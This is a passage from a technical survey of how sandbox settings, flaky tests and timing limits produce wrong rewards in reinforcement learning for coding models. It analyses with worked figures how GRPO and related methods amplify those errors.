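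In SWE-Gym, 22 tasks from Modin, a library that spreads work on large data tables over many processor cores, ran out of memory at 8 GiB but passed at 16 GiB. Amazon's training sandboxes normally had 8 GiB, with 16 GiB for a few demanding projects. A team that checked its settings only on SWE-bench Verified could easily have missed these memory failures.

Even a careful list of settings may not match the sandbox that runs. In 116 of 7,514 stored readings from SWE-Gym sandboxes, the declared and actual memory differed, with one at 8 GiB and the other at 16 GiB. In another check, six sandboxes labeled as having no outbound access could all reach the internet, because the software that created them had added the label without installing the block.

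### Rerunning the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

Ding and colleagues checked whether they could reproduce a large set of old verdicts. The verdicts came from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, tests each new version on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and builds on the versions it keeps. Its developers had released an archive of 6,006 evaluations, each recording how one version of the agent did on one task.

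The researchers selected 1,929 of these, covering 15 versions of the agent, including the best. They ran the tests on each archived patch three times with four CPUs and three times with a quarter of a CPU. Every run used a fresh container with 8 GiB of memory and no network access. All 11,574 runs finished, and none exceeded its time or memory limit.

Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave mixed verdicts with four CPUs. Both were of the same task, from the documentation tool Sphinx, and they were also the only two in which the majority verdict changed when the researchers cut the processor time to a sixteenth. This result is compatible with Amazon's experiment, where four tasks in 500 (0.8%) depended on the processor, although the verdicts look less sensitive here. With one unstable task among 200, the researchers' 95% upper bound on the true share of such tasks is 2.35%. The 200 tasks also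 come from only three projects, with nearly three quarters from the web framework Django.

More verdicts differed from the archive. In 23 evaluations (1.19%), all six new runs agreed with one another but contradicted the original verdict. They came from four tasks:

- Seven evaluations were of an Astropy task whose official list of required tests had changed since the original run. The change removed a test that the original run had not reported as passing.
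- Nine were of two Sphinx tasks with tests that fetch a web address. The original runs had network access and the new ones did not.
- Seven were of one Django task, and the researchers could not explain them.

The Django results reversed when a member of the team repeated the whole experiment on a second machine. These seven evaluations had passed in all 42 runs on the first machine but failed in all 42 on the second, with database errors that matched the failures in the original archive. The code versions and patches were identical on both machines, so something nobody had recorded caused the difference. The researchers had already controlled the image, network, processor and memory, which suggests that a list of declared settings can omit a condition that affects a particular test.

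Overall, the two machines gave the same verdict in 99.49% of matching runs. With four CPUs, their majority verdicts differed for ten of the 1,929 evaluations. Apart from the Django task, the differences involved the Sphinx task already known to be unstable and tests that check whether data stored in Django's cache expires on time.

None of this changed which version of the agent came out best, because that version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, a gap too large for a few wrong verdicts to close. Wrong verdicts do more harm in a training run, because under GRPO each one affects a whole group of rollouts.

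### Images and packages that change over time

Ding and colleagues then replaced the images with rebuilt ones, which were available for all 200 tasks by October 2026. They used these to rerun each of the 1,929 evaluations three times on the second machine. The majority verdict changed in 16 cases (0.83%), eight from Astropy, seven from Django and one from Sphinx.

The eight Astropy evaluations failed in every run with the old images and passed in every run with the rebuilt ones. The old images contained version 7.4.0 of pytest, the program that finds and runs the tests, and their logs show errors in the test suites. The rebuilt images contained version 7.1.2. The researchers did not change pytest alone, so they can't be certain that it caused the difference. The other eight changes involved tests that were unstable or sensitive to timing, and some of those results might have changed without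 new images.

A rebuilt image can differ from the original even if nobody has edited its build instructions. In *How to run SWE-bench Verified in one hour on one machine* (2025), Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI explains that the instructions for SWE-bench images mostly don't fix exact package versions. One Django task, for example, requires version 3.3.2 or later of the asgiref library, so the result depends on which versions are available on the day of the build. If a package has disappeared or moved to another address, the build fails. This is a growing risk for SWE-bench, since some of its tasks date from 2015. Adamczewski managed to build 2,290 of the 2,294 images and published them so that other people could download the same files instead of building their own.

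He also lost a day to a setting that worked in some images but caused a crash in others. To save space, he told pip, the program that installs Python packages, not to keep copies of its downloads. The documented way to do this is to set an option to 1. This worked in newer images but crashed older versions of pip, which needed the option set to 0 instead.

Downloading a finished image solves only part of the problem if the sandbox has network access. Version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks by typing commands, supplied a finished image for each of its 89 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) reviewed the tasks for version 2.1 and found nine that depended on something on the internet that had since changed. Blocking the network would keep such changes from affecting the tests, but it would also break any test that needs the network, as Amazon's experiment showed.

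Because of these difficulties, organisations that run the same benchmark often leave out different tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says it excludes 16 of the 500 tasks (3.2%) because they don't run reliably on its systems, typically because the tests need the network or the project is incompatible with the specified packages. OpenAI left out 23 tasks (4.6%) when it evaluated GPT-5, and Anthropic left out 11 (2.2%) for Claude Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic later fixed the problems and used all 500. These shares are close to the 3% of tasks that depended on conditions in Amazon's experiment. Many of the tasks Epoch AI excludes work elsewhere, since at least one model on another leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16.

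### Memory and time while the agent works

So far only the grading conditions have changed, while the patch has stayed the same. But the limits of the sandbox in which a model writes its patch also affect what the model can do, as well as how its work is graded. Gian Segato studied this in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), after the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container faults, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

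The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced the memory and processor specifications that Terminal-Bench gives for each task. A container has a guaranteed allocation, which the system reserves for it, and a hard limit. If the container exceeds the hard limit for memory, the system kills it. Anthropic had set both the allocation and the limit to the specified amount, so the system killed any container that exceeded that amount of memory, even briefly. The official leaderboard used a system that tolerated short peaks.

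Segato ran the benchmark with the same Claude model under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Container faults fell at each step, from 5.8% in the strictest setting to 2.1% with three times the specified resources and 0.5% with no limit. The model's scores changed no more than chance would explain up to three times the specified resources, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. From there to no limit, faults fell by only 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost four. The total gain from strict enforcement to no limit was six points.

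The gain above three times the specification probably came from approaches that need a lot of memory. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models began by installing a large set of standard data-science packages. With a low memory limit, the container crashed during the installation, before they had written any of the solution. Other AI models wrote the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which worked with either a low or a high limit. The resource setting therefore influences which approach succeeds, and in training it would influence which approach a model learns.

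The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 percentage points. Segato also noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the service that runs the model responds more slowly when busy, but he did not measure this formally.

Segato recommends setting the hard limit well above the guaranteed allocation, high enough to prevent most of the crashes but not so high that the scores change. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the allocation did this. In response to the findings, the benchmark's developers corrected eight tasks in version 2.1 that had given at least one valid approach too few resources to finish consistently. For version 4.0, they used Segato's method to reset the time, processor and memory limits, and gave agents eight hours for every task.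 Timeouts and errors were less frequent than in version 3.0, and the most capable models now rarely or never reach the time limit.

### Time limits on busy machines

For programming-contest tasks, the main risk is that a correct program will exceed the time limit, because the machines that run the tests may be busy with other parts of the training job.

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, measured how unreliable timing can be. To reward programs for speed, they ranked each program's running time against those of human solutions to the same problem. At first they ran the tests on the training machines, where the programs competed for processor time with the language model and the software that managed its attempts. When they reran unchanged code there, its rank moved by an average of 41.2 percentage points, enough to take a program from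 among the fastest to slower than the typical human solution.

The researchers tried to correct the timings with a formula, using 36,660 pairs of measurements from the busy machines and a separate cluster that isolated each program. The corrected values predicted the isolated timings worse than a simple average would have. They therefore moved the tests to the separate cluster, where the ranking they chose shifted by only about three points between repeated measurements.

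Most training systems reward only correctness, so timing matters only for programs that run close to the time limit. In Chambon and colleagues' collection, the original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, and 99% took less than 0.463 seconds. With a ten-second limit, that 99% could take 20 times as long and still pass. With a one-second limit, some correct programs would fail if they took a little over twice as long. The researchers also wrote larger tests to reveal differences in speed, and 1% of these took more than 3.7 seconds. Those tests could take at most 2.7 times as long before exceeding a ten-second limit.

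Some teams adjust the limit to the problem. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), the limit is three times the running time of a known correct solution, but never less than ten seconds or more than 30:

limit = min(30, max(10, 3 × t))

where t is the running time of the correct solution in seconds. This protects quick programs best. If the correct solution takes two seconds, the limit is ten, and an equally fast program can tolerate a fivefold slowdown. If it takes five seconds, the limit is 15 and the margin is threefold. If it takes 20 seconds, the maximum of 30 applies, and a program that runs half as slowly again as usual will reach the limit. Correct solutions to the slowest problems are therefore the most likely to fail on a busy machine.

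Some programs that time out would fail even with a longer time limit. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), researchers gave timed-out contest programs 100 times as long to finish, and between 5% and 14% of them, depending on the setting, ran out of memory instead. The original runs didn't reveal the memory problem because a grader reports only the first limit a program reaches.

Tests of whole projects can also time out when a machine is overloaded. The number of gradings run at once can therefore change the result, though few people would think to record it. The SWE-bench documentation recommends running fewer gradings in parallel than three quarters of the number of processor cores (fewer than 12 on a 16-core machine), and never more than 24, because too many will compete for resources and slow one another down.

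Disk space can be a bottleneck as well as the processor. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a coding model, container images nearly filled the disks of the machines that ran the sandboxes. This triggered frequent clean-up, which slowed some sandboxes until they timed out. These failures were rare and hard to reproduce, and the team at first blamed its training algorithm.

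## How does an unreliable test turn into a wrong reward?

A test that fails once in fifty runs can still distort training. A bug fix may be required to pass it even when the test is unrelated to the bug. Its failures add to those of every other required test, and GRPO can then turn one wrong verdict into a large update. The failure rates in the worked examples below are hypothetical, and most examples assume that the runs are independent.

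### How a flaky test gets into a task

Suppose a project has a test that passes 90% of the time, whatever the code does. A pipeline that builds training tasks runs the test once before applying the reference patch and once after:

| Before the patch | After the patch | Probability | What the pipeline infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | The test is pass-to-pass |
| fail | pass | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | The test is fail-to-pass |
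| pass | fail | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | The patch breaks the test |
| fail | fail | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | The test is broken anyway |

If a test passes 90% of the time, there is a 9% chance that the pipeline will list it as fail-to-pass by accident. For a test with pass probability q, the chance is q(1 − q), which is highest (25%) when the test passes half the time. If a project has ten independent tests with q = 0.9, each task built from it will have 0.9 accidental fail-to-pass tests on average, and 61% of the tasks will have at least one.

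The risk depends on how many tests the pipeline runs. For the original SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues ran only the tests from the pull request's test patch, so an unrelated flaky test could enter a task only if it was among them. For *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) ran each project's full test suite before and after the fix. This detects more unintended side effects, but it also means that any flaky test in the project could enter the task. They therefore reran each candidate task three times and kept only the tasks whose results did not change.

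With three agreeing runs on each side, the test in the example would have to fail three times in a row and then pass three times in a row. The probability of that is 0.1³ × 0.9³, or about 0.07%.

This figure is too optimistic if the runs are not independent. Golubev and colleagues found that inconsistent results came mostly from calls to external services and from floating-point inaccuracies. If a service is down for all three runs before the patch and back up for all three runs after it, a test that depends on the service fails every run before the patch and can pass every run after it, so it enters the task by accident. Three runs in quick succession may therefore give little more protection than one.

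An accidental fail-to-pass test does limited harm if the task also has a real one. Wrong patches still fail the real test, and correct patches lose their reward only when the flaky test fails, which is 10% of the time. But sometimes the accidental test is the only one. Suppose a pull request rewords a log message, and its new tests would have passed without the change. The pipeline should reject this task for having no fail-to-pass test, but accepts it because of the flaky test. A correct patch then gets a reward of 1 in 90% of gradings, and so does an empty patch or any other patch that breaks nothing. The false positive rate is 90% and the false negative rate is 10%, so Youden's J is zero and the reward carries no information about whether the model fixed the issue.

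The empty-patch check catches this task nine times out of ten, because the empty patch passes that often. If the flaky test passed only half the time, a single check would miss the problem half the time.

A fail-to-pass test can also be relevant to the issue and still be unreliable. If the bug is a race condition that makes the test fail in four runs out of five, an empty patch will wrongly pass 20% of the time. Three runs before the fix would all fail about 51% of the time, so even a pipeline that requires three agreeing runs would accept about half of such tasks.

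### How small failure rates add up

More often, a flaky test passes during validation and becomes one of the pass-to-pass tests. A test that fails 2% of the time has an 89% chance of passing six validation runs in a row. After that, every correct patch has to pass it too.

If a task has n independent flaky tests, each with failure rate f, the chance that they reject a correct patch is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

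If failures are independent, five tests that each fail 2% of the time reject 9.6% of correct patches, and fifty tests that each fail once in 1,000 runs reject 4.9%. If the five tests always fail together, they reject only 2%. Flaky tests often fail in clusters, so the true figure for a real project with five such tests may lie between 2% and 9.6%.

Ding and colleagues saw such rejections when they regraded patches that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Pro. In one set of Go tasks, an intermittent crash made two of 146 accepted patches fail at least one repeated run with the network off. The same crash also made one task's reference patch fail one of its three baseline runs.

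Estimates of how many tasks have this problem vary widely. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling from language models, found flaky tests in 34 of the 300 tasks (11%) in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. For some of the models' solutions to these tasks, the verdict changed from run to run. Amazon's check of SWE-bench Verified found flaky tests in two of 500 tasks. The two studies used different tasks, images and patches, so neither figure will necessarily hold for another collection of tasks.

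Requiring every test to pass makes false negatives more common, but it makes lucky passes rarer. If a wrong patch fails three independent tests, and each has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the patch gets through only once in 1,000 gradings. The danger is greater when a single test checks the fix. Ding and colleagues also regraded 112 patches that the official tests had rejected, and one of them passed a single run after failing all its others. They did not isolate the cause. (Nine more passed every run, which contradicts the official verdict but isn't flakiness.)

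### One wrong verdict in a group of eight

Suppose the model attempts a hard task eight times and every solution is wrong. If the tests reject all eight, the group has no effect on the model. Now suppose one of the wrong solutions passes by luck:

- The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125.
- The standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331.
- The lucky solution's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65.
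- The advantage of each of the others is (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38.

The training step then makes the lucky solution more likely and the other seven less likely, although all eight were wrong. On an easy task the reverse can happen. If all eight solutions are correct and a flaky test rejects one, that solution gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. (These figures use the population standard deviation. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, uses the sample version, which gives 2.47 and 0.35.)

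GRPO gives a lucky pass the same advantage as a genuine solution. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. GRPO uses clipping to restrict how far one update can move the model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues note that clipping does not limit the advantage itself and has little effect on the first update after the model produces its attempts.

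Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show how much a single verdict can change the size of an update. If k of the G rollouts in a group pass, the GRPO update is proportional to

√(k(G − k)) / G

multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the passing rollouts and the average direction that favours the failing ones. For a group of eight, the first factor is 0 if nobody passes, 0.33 if one rollout passes and 0.5 if four do. So one lucky pass takes a group from no update at all to about two thirds of the maximum factor. The direction of that update is the difference between one wrong solution and seven other wrong solutions, so the whole gradient from the group is noise.

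Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward, which Bay and Yearick call silent, are common. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate that 43% of groups of eight are silent if each rollout has a 10% chance of passing, and 66% if the chance is 5%. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems of widely varying difficulty.

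Sakib calculates how often random rejections would give mixed rewards to a group of eight correct solutions. If each solution has a 2% chance of rejection, 15% of groups receive mixed rewards. The share rises to 34% at a 5% chance and 57% at 10%. The five flaky tests in the earlier example would affect 55% of groups if they failed independently, but only 15% if all five always failed together. If an outage made all eight solutions fail, they would receive the same reward and the group would provide no training signal.

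Even if such random errors largely cancel out over many groups, they make individual updates less reliable and take up space in the training batch.

### Very easy and very hard tasks

Rare outcomes get the largest advantages, and on very easy or very hard tasks a large share of the rare outcomes can be errors. Suppose the tests wrongly accept 1% of incorrect solutions and wrongly reject 1% of correct ones:

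| Share of solutions that are correct | Share of rewards of 1 that are wrong | Share of rewards of 0 that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 50% |

Half of the solutions that the training step strongly encourages on the hardest task in the table are wrong, and half of those it strongly discourages on the easiest task are correct.

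A task of medium difficulty is much less sensitive to a flaky failure. If four of eight solutions are correct and a flaky test rejects one of them, the three that still pass get +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. The update wrongly penalises one correct solution, but it still rewards the other three and penalises the four incorrect ones.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) shows mathematically that dividing by the standard deviation makes updates disproportionately noisy for tasks whose rewards vary little. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, reduces the effect without removing it. In Bay and Yearick's formula, the factor for a group with one pass in eight is 44% of the factor for an evenly split group under Dr. GRPO, compared with 66% under GRPO.

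DAPO, the variant that Golubev and colleagues used, discards silent groups. This saves computation, but it can also concentrate the errors. If the model cannot solve a task and the tests wrongly accept 1% of its attempts, about 92% of the task's groups of eight are silent, and DAPO discards them. The other 8% contain a lucky pass, so every update from this task is noise. In the second stage of training, Golubev and colleagues also removed tasks that the model had never solved, but a single lucky pass would keep such a task in.

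Many tasks are far from medium difficulty. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups of rollouts in software engineering training tend to be highly skewed towards passes or failures, whereas the reward is most informative when about half the rollouts pass.

### Rewards for the fraction of tests passed

One remedy is partial credit. If the reward is the fraction of tests that pass, one flaky failure among 60 tests lowers the reward from 1 to 0.983 instead of to 0.

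This works well when the solutions in a group really differ. Suppose a group has four correct solutions and four wrong ones that each pass half the tests. If a flaky test fails for one correct solution, that solution's advantage falls only from +1.00 to +0.95, compared with a fall to −0.77 under the all-or-nothing rule.

However, partial credit gives almost no protection when all eight solutions are correct. Seven have a reward of 1 and one has 0.983, so the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it makes the advantages −2.65 and +0.38, the same as with an all-or-nothing reward. Without the division, the unlucky solution's advantage would be only −0.015, compared with −0.875 for an all-or-nothing reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes how the division also magnifies noise in other finely graded rewards. In its experiments, which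 used a learned reward model rather than tests, leaving out the division improved the results.

On hard tasks, partial credit can even make flaky failures more harmful. Suppose eight wrong patches all fail the same fail-to-pass test and pass everything else. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they all score 0, and a flaky failure in a pass-to-pass test changes nothing. With partial credit, they would all get the same score above 0, but any flaky failure can break the tie. The five flaky tests from the earlier example would break it in about 55% of groups. Exact ties are probably less common when solutions vary more. On contest problems, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* found three or more different rewards in 77.5% of the groups that weren't silent.

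Mehta and colleagues combined the two rules when they trained a coding model on 1,700 tasks. On tasks from code repositories, the reward was the fraction of fail-to-pass tests passed, but it dropped to 0 if any pass-to-pass test failed. A patch that passed three of 12 fail-to-pass tests scored 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but broke one of 100 pass-to-pass tests scored 0. The model therefore couldn't earn a reward for adding a feature if it broke an old one. If one of the 12 fail-to-pass tests is flaky and fails, a correct patch loses only a twelfth of its reward, but if a flaky pass-to-pass test fails, the patch scores 0. If each of the 100 pass-to-pass tests failed independently once in 1,000 runs, 9.5% of correct patches would score 0.

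Partial credit also has a drawback unrelated to flakiness, because a solution can pass most of the tests and still be far from correct. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward* describes a brute-force program that passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. The researchers compared the two kinds of reward using three models and two training algorithms. With GRPO, partial credit sped up early learning for their main model, but across all the comparisons, the final share of problems solved on the first attempt was between 2.2 percentage points lower and 0.3 points higher with partial credit. They did not vary how flaky the tests were, so the results don't show which reward works better with unreliable tests.

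## How much random reward error can training tolerate?

Random reward errors weaken the training signal, but they don't reverse it as long as the tests accept correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. Researchers disagree about how much these errors reduce accuracy. In one set of experiments, the same error rates lowered one model's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and another's by 27.

### Why the signal shrinks

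An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the solution is correct, and not on anything else about it. Suppose the tests accept incorrect solutions at the false positive rate (FPR) and reject correct ones at the false negative rate (FNR). Because the reward is 1 or 0, a solution's average reward is its chance of passing:

- for a correct solution, 1 − FNR
- for an incorrect solution, FPR

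The gap between these two averages is

J = 1 − FNR − FPR

which statisticians call Youden's J. Perfect tests have J = 1. If the tests reject 15% of correct solutions and accept 5% of incorrect ones, the average rewards are 0.85 and 0.05, so J is 0.8. Correct solutions still earn more, but the gap is a fifth smaller than it should be.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, which leaves the gap at J. It then divides by the group's standard deviation σ, which makes the gap J/σ. The errors change σ as well. If b is the share of the model's solutions to a task that are incorrect, the share that pass in a large group is

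q = (1 − b)(1 − FNR) + b × FPR

and σ = √(q(1 − q)). Without errors, the standard deviation would be σ₀ = √(b(1 − b)) and the gap would be 1/σ₀. The errors therefore multiply the average update by

J × σ₀ / σ

as El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show. This factor is also the correlation between the reward that the tests give and the correct reward. In Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by σ, the factor is simply J.

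Here is the GRPO factor for tasks of different difficulty:

| Share of solutions that are correct | FNR 10%, FPR 0 | FNR 0, FPR 10% | FNR 10%, FPR 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.26 |

On a task that the model solves 1% of the time, a false negative rate of 10% leaves 95% of the average update, while a false positive rate of 10% leaves only 29%. On a task that it nearly always solves, these figures are reversed. In the 29% cases, most of the variation in rewards comes from errors, and dividing by that variation shrinks the real signal. So a flaky test that rejects correct patches does little harm while the model rarely solves a task, but does more as the model improves.

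### When the model learns, drifts or gets worse

Rad and colleagues use this gap to predict how b changes during training. They treat the model as choosing between a correct and an incorrect solution, and follow the log-odds of choosing the incorrect one, log(b/(1 − b)). The average update lowers the log-odds by η × b(1 − b) × J/σ, where η is the learning rate. A small change in the log-odds changes b by b(1 − b) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the rate of change

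db/dt = −η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

where t is the number of training steps. Everything on the right except J is positive whenever b is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, the share of incorrect solutions falls towards zero.
- If J is zero, the tests accept both kinds of solution equally often, and there is no average change in either direction.
- If J is below zero, the share of incorrect solutions rises towards 100%.

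For example, take a task on which 80% of the model's solutions are incorrect, and set η to 0.1:

| FPR | FNR | J | σ | Change in the incorrect share per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | −0.64 percentage points |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.47 | −0.38 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.49 | +0.05 points |

The equation describes the average update, but real updates scatter around it because each group has few rollouts. Rad and colleagues show that this scatter is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. If b is exactly 1, the model never finds a correct solution, so there is nothing correct to reinforce and the equation predicts no progress.

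Flaky tests rarely reduce J to zero, because that requires accepting incorrect solutions as often as correct ones. It does happen in the task described earlier, where the only fail-to-pass test is flaky and unrelated to the issue.

### False positives and false negatives in code training

To test these predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. They took the verdicts of the problems' tests as correct and flipped them at random, separately for each rollout. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps with groups of eight rollouts. They then measured how often the model solved 594 other problems on the first attempt:

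| FPR | FNR | J | Accuracy | Change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

As the theory predicts, the model improved when J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero and got worse when J was negative. But the collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the equation implies. For a task of average difficulty, the first updates should have been only about 7% as large as with error-free rewards. Rad and colleagues suggest that a worsening model may write longer answers, which exceed the length limit and get a reward of 0 even if they were heading towards a correct solution. This would lower J further.

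At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The difference of 1.4 points is about eight problems out of 594, so it could be partly chance, but it is also expected because the starting model solved only about 13% of the problems and false positives weaken the signal most on hard tasks. If every problem had this average difficulty, then by the formula above the first updates would be 52% of their normal size with only false negatives and 23% with only false positives. The measured gains were 40% and 23% of the gain without errors. The calculation is only a rough guide, since it also gives 52% for J = 0.7, where the measured gain was 73%.

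### Errors in single rollouts and in whole groups

Two kinds of error can have the same J but affect training very differently. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye compared errors that affect one rollout with errors that affect a whole group in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, using groups of 16 rollouts. The reward was the fraction of a problem's three tests that passed.

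In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result in a group, turning all passes into failures and all failures into passes. They repeated this with fresh random choices each time a problem came up. They then scored the model on 90 other problems with the correct test results, and averaged two evaluations near the end of training:

| Share of groups inverted | J | Average score | Change from training without errors |
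|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 points |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 |

These losses are surprisingly small with up to 30% of groups inverted, but the uncertainty is larger than the losses. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Errors harmed training more when they affected individual rollouts or tests rather than whole groups. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B with either all the results of 10% of rollouts inverted, or 10% of individual test results inverted. The best score during training fell by 3.0 to 4.6 points, but by less than one point when they inverted 10% of whole groups. They ran each single-rollout and single-test setting only once or twice, so the exact sizes of those drops are uncertain.

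Inverting a whole group does less damage because it keeps the rollouts in order. If every reward r becomes 1 − r, the group mean m becomes 1 − m and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage A becomes −A. If this happens to a share f of groups, the average advantage is

(1 − f) × A + f × (−A) = (1 − 2f) × A

With f = 20%, the average update still points in the right direction but is 60% of its normal size. A group of 16 correct solutions still produces no update, because all its rewards change from 1 to 0 together and the advantages remain zero. But if 10% of individual rollouts have their rewards inverted at random, 81% of such groups get mixed rewards, and their updates are pure noise.

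Flaky tests are closer to the more harmful case because a test that fails now and then rejects individual rollouts. An outage that makes a whole group fail removes the group's training signal instead of inverting its rewards. The finding that training can survive 20% or 30% of inverted groups is therefore weak evidence that it can tolerate flaky tests.

Part of the model's progress also came from a signal that the errors did not affect. Training penalized any answer without a code block by 0.25, and Plesner and colleagues left this penalty unchanged. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before it finished an answer, so learning to finish would raise its score. Even with half the groups inverted, when the test results carried no useful information on average, the best score averaged 0.599, compared with 0.487 before training.

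### Results from mathematics

Most other experiments use mathematics problems, where a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a share of the questions. According to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on the MATH-500 benchmark with 40% reversed (J = 0.2), compared with 75.85% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed (J = 0.4), although the theory predicts that it would keep learning.

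El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the rewards of single rollouts at random and trained five small models with Dr. GRPO. These are their results before they applied a correction for the errors:

| Model | Benchmark | No errors | FPR 10%, FNR 20% (J = 0.7) | FPR 30%, FNR 40% (J = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
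| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

The largest loss was 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.1, and the smallest was 0.2 points, for Llama-3.2-3B at J = 0.3. The 3B model did better with more errors than with fewer, which suggests that chance affected these results a good deal, or that training added little to what the model could already do. The researchers used one random seed per setting, so we can't tell how much the results would vary across seeds.

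### Does noise only slow learning?

Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate": as long as J is above zero, errors slow the model down but it eventually reaches the same accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that errors lower the final accuracy. The two results rest on different assumptions, and the experiments also differ in several ways:

| | Rad and colleagues | Plesner and colleagues | El Mansouri and colleagues |
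|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Python problems | Python problems | Mathematics |
| Rollouts per group | 8 | 16 | 5 |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | none | none | weak |
| Clipping | yes | yes | no |
| Loss with errors in single rollouts, J = 0.7 to 0.8 | 2.2 points | 3.6 to 3.9 points (best score) | 1.8 to 12.8 points |

Real training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning shows up as lower accuracy. The slowdown can become much worse late in training. For a task with a 10% false negative rate and no false positives, Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that going from 50% to 90% correct takes about a quarter more steps than it would without errors, but going from 50% to 99% takes 2.1 times as many. At 99%, nearly all solutions are correct, so most of the zero rewards go to correct solutions.

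The equation's prediction about final accuracy remains untested. Rad and colleagues' runs with J above zero were all consistent with slower progress towards the same result, but they ended after two passes through the data, and the researchers say they don't know where the curves would have levelled off.

**The KL penalty.** Many training programs subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. The model then settles where the push from the rewards balances the pull of the penalty. Errors weaken the push, so the balance point is lower, and longer training does not help. In El Mansouri and colleagues' analysis of GRPO, the share s of correct solutions settles at a value that satisfies

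s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − s₀)/s₀) × exp(−J/(βσ)))

where s₀ is the starting model's share, β is the strength of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards at s. Take a task that the starting model solves 10% of the time, with β = 0.5. Without errors, repeated updates bring the share close to 100%. With false positive and false negative rates of 10% each, it settles at about 82%.

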